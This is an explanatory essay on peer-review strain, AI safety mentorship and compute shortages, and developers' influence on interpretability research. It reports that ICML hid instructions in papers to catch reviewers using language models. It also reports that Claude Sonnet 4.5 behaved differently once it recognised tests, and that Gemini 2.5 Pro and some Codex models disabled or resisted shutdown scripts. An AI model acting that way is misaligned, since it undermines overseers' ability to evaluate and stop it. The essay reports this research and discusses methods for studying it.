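AI adds to the problem because authors can use it to write more papers and reviewers can use it to review papers without reading them. In 2026 ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. The chairs treated this only as one sign of poor quality, because detectors make mistakes. They also found many submissions with references to papers that don't exist. At least three people checked each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected all those with confirmed fake references. It did not publish the number of machine-written reviews or of papers with fake references.

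Some authors may also have duplicated their own work. ICLR described possible cases of people submitting several slightly different versions of one paper without mentioning the others. The ICML chairs were similarly worried about "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). Each version needs a full set of reviewers but adds little evidence.

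ICML also tested whether rules on AI use change the outcome of reviewing. One rule banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule, the organisers switched a random tenth to the ban.

Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in decisions. Reviewers accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the rest, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7 percent longer under the looser rule, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer. In a second test, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned rules to reviewers and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores were again almost identical, and so were the area chairs' ratings.

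Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes these results harder to interpret. ICML hid instructions in the papers that told language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. The method caught only reviewers who copied a model's output carelessly. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model.

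The trial therefore measured the effect of a rule, and the effect of AI use itself could be larger. In the second test, the results were compatible with the looser rule raising or lowering scores by up to about 0.07 points. If the rule changed AI use by 69 percentage points, as the survey answers suggest, then using a model changes a score by at most about 0.1 points. But an AI-text detector found a difference of only 13 percentage points between the two groups' reviews. If the detector's figure is the better measure, the trial cannot rule out an effect of half a point on the score, which would matter for a borderline paper. The trial also did not test whether reviewers using AI were better at recognising good papers.

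In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. They at first found that AI-assisted reviews were more favorable to AI-assisted papers, but the pattern changed once they took the papers' quality into account.

### More researchers or more papers each?

Reviewing can keep up more easily when the extra papers come from new researchers, who can eventually review as well as write. If the same researchers each write twice as many papers, the reviewing work doubles but the number of reviewers stays the same.

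In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv came from more authors and how much from more output per author. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by the average credit per author. Growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9 percent of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025. When they credited only first authors, which avoids any effect of longer author lists, the figure was 91.1 percent.

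Those percentages hide a change among established authors.

| Authors on arXiv in computer science | Number | Papers each, 2021 | Papers each, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returning after an absence in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Active in 2021 but not 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |

People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41 percent. The average for all authors hardly changed because the many newcomers each wrote far fewer papers. Multiplying the columns shows that the established authors' extra papers made up about a quarter of the total increase. The increase came mainly from growth in the number of authors.

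About three-quarters of the authors who first posted on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, often in engineering or the life sciences. Some had changed fields, while others had stayed in their field and started posting their papers on arXiv. Many may be able to review, though not necessarily on the topics with the most submissions.

Neither calculation isolates the effect of AI-written text. Someone who publishes a first paper with a language model's help counts as a new author, and an established author who uses one to write a fourth paper counts as having higher output. ICLR's chairs say much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of research.

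Growth in the number of computer science authors is very unlikely to explain the surge in 2026, because that number took four years to double and ICLR submissions tripled in one year. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author across open repositories and says AI tools are helping to drive the growth. ICLR's chairs say that much of the latest rise at machine learning conferences comes from papers on which no author is qualified to review. These made up about 20 percent of ICLR's 2026 submissions. A quarter of them were rejected without full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

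Resubmission can also increase the reviewing load without any new research. If conferences accept 25 percent of submissions and authors resubmit 80 percent of rejected papers, each paper goes through review 2.5 times on average. In a simulated research community, *Science Utopia?* (2026) found that adding researchers left the load at about two reviews per active reviewer, while allowing resubmission raised it to 6.6. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but noisy decisions give authors a good reason to resubmit.

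Counts of distinct authors are the best of these figures for judging how fast the field has grown, even though they include people who moved from other fields. Submissions to one conference are a weaker guide because they also rise when authors resubmit, split their work into more papers or switch from another conference. The jump in submissions at ICLR 2027 is a much better measure of demand for reviewers than of growth in research. Numbers of machine-written reviews or fake references do not measure field growth at all.

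### Limits on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, calling the rule a stopgap while it improved its moderation. Its moderators are volunteers who check that a submission is suitable but do not review it. September's submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September in total, and 1 percent more per day. One month of data cannot show how many papers would have arrived without the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. Most authors also write far fewer than two papers a month, and the limit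 does not slow growth that comes from more people writing papers.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is restricting how much science enters the record to what its volunteers have time to moderate. Productive researchers with sound results now have to wait, and even rejected submissions count towards the monthly limit. These are real drawbacks, but the burden on moderators is also real, and the limit delays good papers without banning them.

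For 2027, ICLR barred anyone from appearing on more than 20 submissions, or on more than one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The first limit could hardly reduce the total number of submissions, because fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded it the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the second limit and found that it would block 3.6 percent of submissions, most of them led by newcomers, without improving the quality of accepted papers. But they assumed that newcomers' papers are as good as everyone else's. Papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors have a low acceptance rate, which suggests that the rule may block more weak papers in practice than it did in the simulation.

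Arbuzov and colleagues would instead have reviewers rank short summaries first and give full reviews only to the most promising papers. In the simulation this takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6 and selects better papers. That result depends on an untested assumption about how well people can judge a paper from its summary. Papers that fail the first stage would also get no written comments.

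### When a preprint has already spread

Mistakes in peer review do less harm if a paper is on arXiv, because people can read it even if it is rejected. Specialists may have tested its claims months before a conference decides. *Rejoinder* (2026) notes that much of the work from leading AI companies comes out as reports that cannot wait for peer review. In research on sparse autoencoders, Nanda's replication and Google DeepMind's negative results also came out as online posts.

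This argument is strongest for work that already has an audience. Anthropic and Google DeepMind can count on people reading what they post, but for an unknown doctoral student, acceptance at a conference may be the best chance of attention. Universities and funders also use acceptance when deciding who gets a job or a grant. ICLR adds that review encourages authors to improve their work before presenting it and helps people outside the field judge which findings are credible.

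Preprints also leave readers to choose what to read, and they cannot go through 40,000 papers a month. Chu and Evans argued that overloaded readers fall back on familiar work, and a preprint server without a reliable filter could make that worse. According to The Decoder, arXiv decided to use external peer review to filter computer science surveys and position papers because it lacks the resources to check their quality itself.

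## Mentors, computing power and model access in AI safety research

Growing fields run short of other resources besides reviewers. AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, also needs experienced supervisors, computing power and access to advanced models. These are often hardest to get in external safety research, which is done outside the frontier developers (companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models).

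Researchers have to share mentors' time and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI experiments. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy them without taking anything from another user, but running the copy takes GPUs. If a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders also depend on its permission and on the staff who arrange access.

### More applicants, but also more mentors

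MATS, a fellowship of about three months, pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, but the programme's own counts show slower growth. The table combines figures from Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023); Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*; and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and *Summer 2026*.

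| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | – | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 to 23 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | – | – |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 100 |

Applications grew about fivefold between Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2026, and nearly doubled between Summer 2024 and Summer 2026. A twentyfold rise to the 1,454 applications of Summer 2025 would mean that the programme started with about 73 applications. That is possible for a new programme, but Transformer gives no starting figure. The total also depends on whether unfinished applications are counted.

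Some of the demand comes from repeat applicants. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* counts 569 previous applicants in the Summer 2026 pool, about a quarter of the total. Like resubmitted papers, repeat applications increase the work of selection without adding anyone to the field.

The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from four in 2023 to 1.2 in 2026. This suggests the shortage has eased, but the ratio doesn't measure how much time mentors spend with fellows. In one large group at MATS, each project has a primary mentor, and some also have co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor.

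The number of applicants also exaggerates how many suitable people go without a place. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 people in the Summer 2026 pool. Of the ranked applicants, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. There were 17 applicants per offer, but only 1.5 ranked applicants. The second figure probably understates demand from suitable people, because automated scoring had removed 1,187 applicants before the mentors' review, and a mentor with one place has little reason to rank a tenth candidate.

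SPAR, a part-time remote programme, has added places faster. It expected to accept more than 200 people in autumn 2025, and Kairos (2026), which runs it, expects to accept well over 500 in the latest round. But applications also rose, from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos reports that strong applications increased more slowly than the total.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research programmes across the field in 2026. The number of different people is probably lower, because some do more than one fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found that 21.5 percent of the more than 600 alumni it covered had done so.

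### Why mentors take time to appear

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that a shortage of senior researchers limited how many juniors an organisation could take on, even when it had the money to hire more. Organisations therefore preferred people who needed little supervision, which left juniors with fewer places to learn. These findings rest on interviewees' impressions, and MATS benefits from demand for training.

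An earlier survey by Rocket and colleagues supports part of the conclusion. Of the MATS mentors surveyed for Winter 2023–24, 95 percent said taking on one more scholar would slow progress on their own projects. But money was the tighter limit that winter, because mentors wanted more scholars than the programme could fund. MATS made room for about 18 more by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour.

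A grant can pay for another student at once, but a shortage of experienced supervisors takes longer to end because they need time to train. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar. A doctorate often takes four or five years, while the main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and some fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. Someone may therefore be ready to supervise a small part-time project within a year or so, but leading a research group usually takes much more experience.

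Suppose one newcomer in five eventually becomes a mentor, nobody leaves, and no mentors come from other fields. If the number of newcomers rises at a steady rate, the number of newcomers per mentor settles at a level that depends on that rate and how long training takes.

| Growth in newcomers | Mentors take 1 year to train | Mentors take 3 years to train |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 1.0 newcomer per mentor | 1.4 |
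| Doubling every year | 5 | 20 |

With the longer training time, a field that doubles every year has 14 times as many newcomers per mentor as one that grows by 20 percent, even though the same share of people become mentors in both. The doubling field has 20 newcomers per mentor until its growth slows, and then the ratio falls. Recruiting experienced researchers from neighbouring fields would help sooner. MATS did something like this on a small scale in Winter 2023–24, when 16 of its 23 listed mentors were new to the programme.

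Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This could happen even if supervision is scarce, because a weak fellow may take up more of a mentor's time than a strong one. Rocket and colleagues say they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. An empty place can therefore mean that mentors are protecting their time, or that too few applicants are good enough.

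AI tools may not reduce the demands on senior researchers soon. The people MATS interviewed said experienced engineers use coding agents far better than beginners, who often accept badly designed code that somebody later has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, beginners will have fewer jobs where they can gain the judgement that mentoring requires.

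### What happens to the people who miss out

Most known outcomes are for people who were accepted to fellowships. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Clay's preliminary figure is that about 80 percent of fellows from several programs are still in AI safety. These rates are high, but the fellowships choose people who already want such careers.

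*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. The available surveys suggest that some fellows would have entered the field anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked the Winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done without MATS, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent mentioned such research with one. In addition, 35 percent of earlier alumni said they would have taken part without pay.

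Some of the ways a fellowship helps a fellow may disadvantage other applicants. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), but they also mentioned a stronger résumé 30 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a reference helps employers choose but may also move one candidate ahead of another for the same job. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

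Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people just above the admission threshold with people just below it, since their abilities should be similar. Selection seems noisy enough for this comparison. MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. The test may still be useful for screening, because the ratings cover only people who had already passed selection.

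One cohort would be too small for a precise answer. Comparing the 126 people offered places in Summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list would reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who later work on AI safety, but could easily miss a difference of 10 points. Several programmes would have to combine their data to detect smaller differences reliably.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the main aim is to get talented people into AI safety quickly, not to recruit only those who would otherwise have stayed out. A comparison could also measure how much sooner people enter the field, by recording how long each group takes to find a first job. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much research the field loses when a good applicant has no mentor.

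### When equal shares are too small

Splitting computing power among too many projects can also waste it, because an experiment that gets half the GPU time it needs may produce nothing. If a useful experiment takes 500 GPU-hours and a funder divides 10,000 equally among more than 20 projects, none of them gets enough to run one.

| Teams | GPU-hours each | Experiments each | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
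| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 15 | 667 | 1 | 15 |
| 20 | 500 | 1 | 20 |
| 25 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a twenty-first team would reduce the total from 20 experiments to none, even though the funder would still hand out all the available hours. This is worse than the stepping-on-toes effect, in which each added team still raises the total.

The loss comes from the equal split. If the 25 teams formed five groups of five, each group would have 2,000 hours, enough for four experiments, bringing the total back to 20. The funder could also give 20 teams 500 hours each and have the other five wait. If teams could save their hours for a second round, each would have 800 and could run one experiment. The small shares would then delay experiments but not waste hours.

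The minimum useful amount of computing varies enormously between projects. Nanda's replication of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 400 GPU-hours would have been ample. By contrast, Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. A cluster of that size uses 10,000 GPU-hours in six minutes. Universities cannot realistically allocate enough computing for such a project, but most safety experiments do not need that much.

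Fellowship budgets fall between these extremes. MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for computing in Summer 2026. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, that buys 4,000 hours, enough for eight of the experiments in the example. At least 17 fellows would have to pool their budgets to retrain Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders at the cost Potts estimated.

By Winter 2027, MATS had doubled the budget to $24,000. This is good evidence that one well-funded programme can quickly increase its supply of computing power, but it doesn't show whether doctoral students or independent researchers can get more without such a programme to pay for GPUs. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science is not organised to support work on the scale of frontier training.

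AI research agents could further increase demand for computing power. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd describes a widely shared strategy of using AI systems to speed up safety research. A team that can run a hundred agents may need fewer junior researchers but more computing power, so the main shortage could shift from mentors to GPUs.

### What outsiders can do with a model

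Outside researchers can get access to a developer's models in several ways.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Sending prompts and studying the answers | No view of the model's internal activity |
| Research credits | The same work on a larger scale | Help with cost, but usually not with depth |
| Deeper access | Depending on the agreement, reading internal activity or retraining the model | Developers must trust the researcher and supply staff time |
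| Early access | Testing a model before its release | Open to few people, often for a short time |

Many studies of behaviour, such as Chupilkin's herding experiments, need only a model's ordinary interface. Research on sparse autoencoders needs the model's activations, so outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet or OpenAI's work on GPT-4 through that interface.

Deeper and early access to models depends more on relationships. According to Transformer, many of the field's researchers, funders and developers' employees know one another socially or have worked together. The founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier developers. Such ties make it easier to share information but harder for outsiders to join. They don't prove that developers choose partners for their connections, since former employees also have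 relevant experience.

Researchers can also enter the field through fellowships such as Anthropic's, which provides funding and mentors from the company. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 percent have published work from the programme. But working with a developer does not guarantee full access to its models. Transformer reports that access varies even among employees, some of whom say they have little more than academics do.

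Some research can be done only inside a company that develops AI models. The people MATS interviewed distinguished between testing a safety idea and putting it into a commercial system. An engineer who makes a model refuse more harmful requests must also check that it still follows instructions, writes good code and gets facts right. That work requires the company's own software and production standards. MATS's report suggests giving fellows large shared codebases for practice. This would teach some of the skills, but not how a particular company's system behaves.

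For other research, open-weight models, which anyone can download, make up for much of the lack of access to private models. Researchers can read their activations, retrain them and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. DeepMind's own test of sparse autoencoders used Gemma, an open-weight model. For methods that should work on many models, using an open-weight model is often better than having brief access to a private one, because other teams can check the result.

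Open models are a weaker substitute when the question concerns the most capable models or a particular company's training. A problem in a developer's newest system may not appear in an older or smaller one. Weights alone do not reveal the data and training decisions that produced a behaviour. Outsiders therefore have a reason to choose questions they can study on open models, and this affects the field's choice of topics as well as its output.

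Large open models also need a lot of hardware, so small teams can be unable to use them even if the weights are free. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 18 gigabytes and fits on one large GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A team that ran it on 16 GPUs would use up 500 GPU-hours in about 31 hours.

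### Temporary or lasting shortages

Growth can also bring the resources newcomers need. A larger field is easier for funders to notice, and some of this year's students will later supervise others. Kairos recently raised $50 million for two years and grew from three staff to 12 in less than a year. SPAR says it offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025 and over 130 the following spring. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity.

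Kairos now estimates that the most promising participants in its programmes start to have an impact in five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. It also believes the field's largest gap has shifted from researchers to generalists, who run organisations and start new projects. These are a growing organisation's judgements about its own work, and having an impact is easier than learning to supervise others.

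The growth in mentors, places and computing budgets is stronger evidence that some shortages are temporary. The MATS stipend cut is the clearest case, because a lack of money had kept out scholars whom mentors were willing to supervise. More funding could have solved that problem within one cohort.

How long the shortage of senior supervision lasts depends on what former fellows do next. If a growing share of them supervise others two or three years later, and mentor hours per fellow hold steady, the shortage is mainly temporary. It is more likely to last if good researchers avoid mentoring, move to jobs where they cannot supervise outsiders, or remain too few even after growth in applications slows. The number of mentors could rise without easing the shortage if each one gave less time.

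The number of sound projects that get enough computing power to run matters more than the number of requests. A scheme could double its budget and still fail if it split the money among too many teams, or if the smallest useful experiment became twice as expensive. Falling computing prices would help only if they outpaced that increase.

More newcomers and money do not by themselves make a developer open its models. The best test of whether the shortage of model access is temporary is how long outsiders must wait before they can study an important behaviour themselves, either in the original model or in an open one that shares it. A steadily shorter wait would suggest that it is. If the newest behaviours keep appearing in private models first, outsiders will remain behind even when they have enough mentors and GPUs.

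## How AI developers shape outside safety research

Developers steer outside researchers towards some questions and away from others by deciding who can study their models. Their publications, tools, fellowships, grants and hiring can also affect what outsiders work on. This influence can be useful, because developers often encounter a problem before anyone else does. It can also lead to herding, if outsiders take up a topic only because a famous company favours it.

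### Six channels of influence

AI developers shape outside research most visibly through their publications. Anthropic's results helped start the rush into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. Company staff also help write research agendas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agenda for the whole field. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to it, though two researchers at the non-profit Apollo Research led the work.

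Free tools draw people to a topic by making the work cheaper. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024, and the company announced a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

Fellowships and joint supervision give company researchers a say in outsiders' projects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes three MATS projects that Google DeepMind's interpretability team supervised. In one, two fellows looked for a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern present in all its training examples, without changing the examples. The team uses all three projects to illustrate the approach it wants others to adopt.

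AI developers can name the topics their grants will fund. In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for research on listed topics, including interpretability and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists this programme and reports finding no comparable support from xAI or Zhipu AI. Since 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also managed a fund that includes money from philanthropists. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, which the forum will have to identify.

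The prospect of a job at an AI company may influence what researchers study, even if they are never hired, because anyone hoping to be hired has a reason to pick a topic the company will recognise. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models. Nobody appears to have measured how many researchers choose topics for this reason.

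Finally, companies decide what their own staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. As a result, people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being able to do research with no commercial use, but thought this would probably be harder now.

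The safety papers that AI companies publish give outsiders an incomplete picture of what deserves attention. IAPS's *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It also identified two approaches that academics and civil society were exploring but none of the company papers covered. The companies may have worked on these privately, since publishing some safety research could help attackers. Either way, an outsider who took every topic from company papers would have missed both.

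### Company names on conference papers

In a 2026 count, about 600 of about 2,300 AI safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 had a link to at least one safety organisation, training programme or funder. The count was based on a search for these groups' names in the papers, and it gives a rough idea of how common formal ties are.

| Organisation | Link to the paper | Papers |
|---|---|---|
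| Google DeepMind | Author's affiliation | 107 |
| OpenAI | Author's affiliation | 74 |
| Anthropic | Author's affiliation | 51 |
| Open Philanthropy | Funding credit | 120 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Funding credit | 10 |

At most about a tenth of the safety papers have an author from any of the three companies. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, appears on about 5 percent, twelve times as many as the next funder.

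A company's name on a paper often means that its staff helped with somebody else's project. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. Other organisations or unaffiliated researchers led the other 65, which are a better sign of its reach among outsiders than the 42 it led.

About three-quarters of the papers had no tracked link, and the linked share is shrinking. It was 16 percent in 2026 (150 of 954 papers), compared with roughly a third in earlier years. Linked organisations are publishing more than before, but most of the growth comes from people with no visible connection to them. Outsiders produce a lot of work on some topics. A commenter on the IAPS study guessed that there might be more than 90 outside papers on unlearning alone, which would exceed the 80 papers the three companies had published on all topics.

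However, the count measures ties, not influence. A doctoral student who gets an idea from an Anthropic blog post and tests it on a Gemma model would be counted as having no tie to either company. The search also missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, and it left out the blog posts and reports where developers publish much of their most widely read work. To find out whether outsiders follow a company, one has to look at what they do after the company changes direction.

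### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. At the start of December 2025, it announced that over the previous year it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, and it urged more researchers in companies and universities to do the same.

1. Choose a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) safe. An example is to stop models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested.
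2. Find a proxy task, meaning something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described real use, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

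Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a single pair of prompts was enough for this. SAEs did no better, despite the effort researchers had put into using them to find cleaner concepts. The result could be misleading if the subtraction itself had made the model behave worse, but the team thought this unlikely.

Nanda and colleagues give three broad reasons for the change. Newer models show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, including awareness that they are being tested. Most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents that take many actions. The team was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they were useful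 until it tried them on practical tasks.

One of the team's own investigations shows what the team means by simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down came first, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

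A critical reply objected to asking how research will pay off within ten years, because Newton and Darwin could not have answered that question about their own work. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue doing it. But the team thinks such work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. The team suggests exploring for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings.

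The team also denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy, and it credits people outside the companies with making the same case earlier, including Christopher Potts, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt. If so, the idea came from outsiders, and a company then promoted it to a larger audience.

Outsiders could apply much of the advice cheaply, since simple methods need less computing power, but other parts suit them less well. The team holds studies of very small models to a higher standard because the findings may not carry over to advanced ones, but many outsiders can afford only small models. One of the team's examples used transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders cannot see. DeepMind's researchers likewise could not investigate another group's finding that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted shutdown after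 the clearer instruction, because those models were closed.

### Did outside researchers follow?

Outsiders quickly adopted the term. In December 2025, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gave the approach its own category and estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on it. This is weak evidence of a response to the announcement, because the estimate does not separate outsiders from company staff and the listed work includes Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, which the DeepMind team was already citing as an example to follow.

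By November 2026 pragmatic interpretability had a place in the academic literature, but only as one option among several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly by academics, describes six research orientations: pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability, studying how models develop during training, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, asking models to explain themselves, and automating the research.

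Several outsiders responded by arguing with DeepMind. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail in the situation that matters. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that only notices a model writing "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a set of careless liars and miss every careful one. The team also advises researchers to keep checking their proxies, so the disagreement is partly about how much checking is enough.

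In *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic who had recently been seeing more of the pragmatic view of interpretability thinks it will select the wrong work. The critic argues that studying a model's internals takes more resources than studying its answers. If researchers must beat methods that need fewer resources on the same task, the projects that survive will be those that improved a score, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding.

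Outsiders who wanted guidance from a developer could also have got the opposite advice within days. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works now. In 2022, researchers had used more than two dozen components, each containing 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. The article reported that Gao's team had since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team did this in models it had trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison with an ordinary model is not quite fair.

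Gao was speaking personally, not for OpenAI. In the discussion that followed, one reader welcomed the prospect of two companies taking different approaches, and another proposed a new laboratory to fully explain one-layer models before moving on to larger ones. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argued that each camp had noticed something important and missed something else. In June 2026, people were still reporting on a workshop about statistical physics for ambitious interpretability.

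DeepMind's announcement clearly changed what outsiders discussed. It is much less clear that it changed what they worked on, because nobody appears to have compared their projects before and after it. One could count how many interpretability papers with no company authors test a method on a safety task against simple alternatives. A rise after December 2025 could still have another cause, because outsiders had seen the same disappointing results and new models as DeepMind. It would be better evidence of herding if the rise were largest among people hoping to work at a company, or among those who cited the announcement instead of the results.

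### Company taste or useful guidance?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, had argued months earlier in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that company leaders' preferences were distorting the field. The article says that attention to mechanistic interpretability should depend on its record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

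Hendrycks thinks interpretability research has a very poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

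Hendrycks also has a theoretical reason to expect failure. A large model takes up terabytes, while a person can follow an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured everything important, the model would not need to be so large. The explanation will often leave out the unusual cases, which matter most for safety. Hendrycks would therefore study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as a meteorologist studies weather systems rather than single molecules.

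*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. It adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a fair reason to continue interpretability research, but it does not show that the research deserves its present share of the field.

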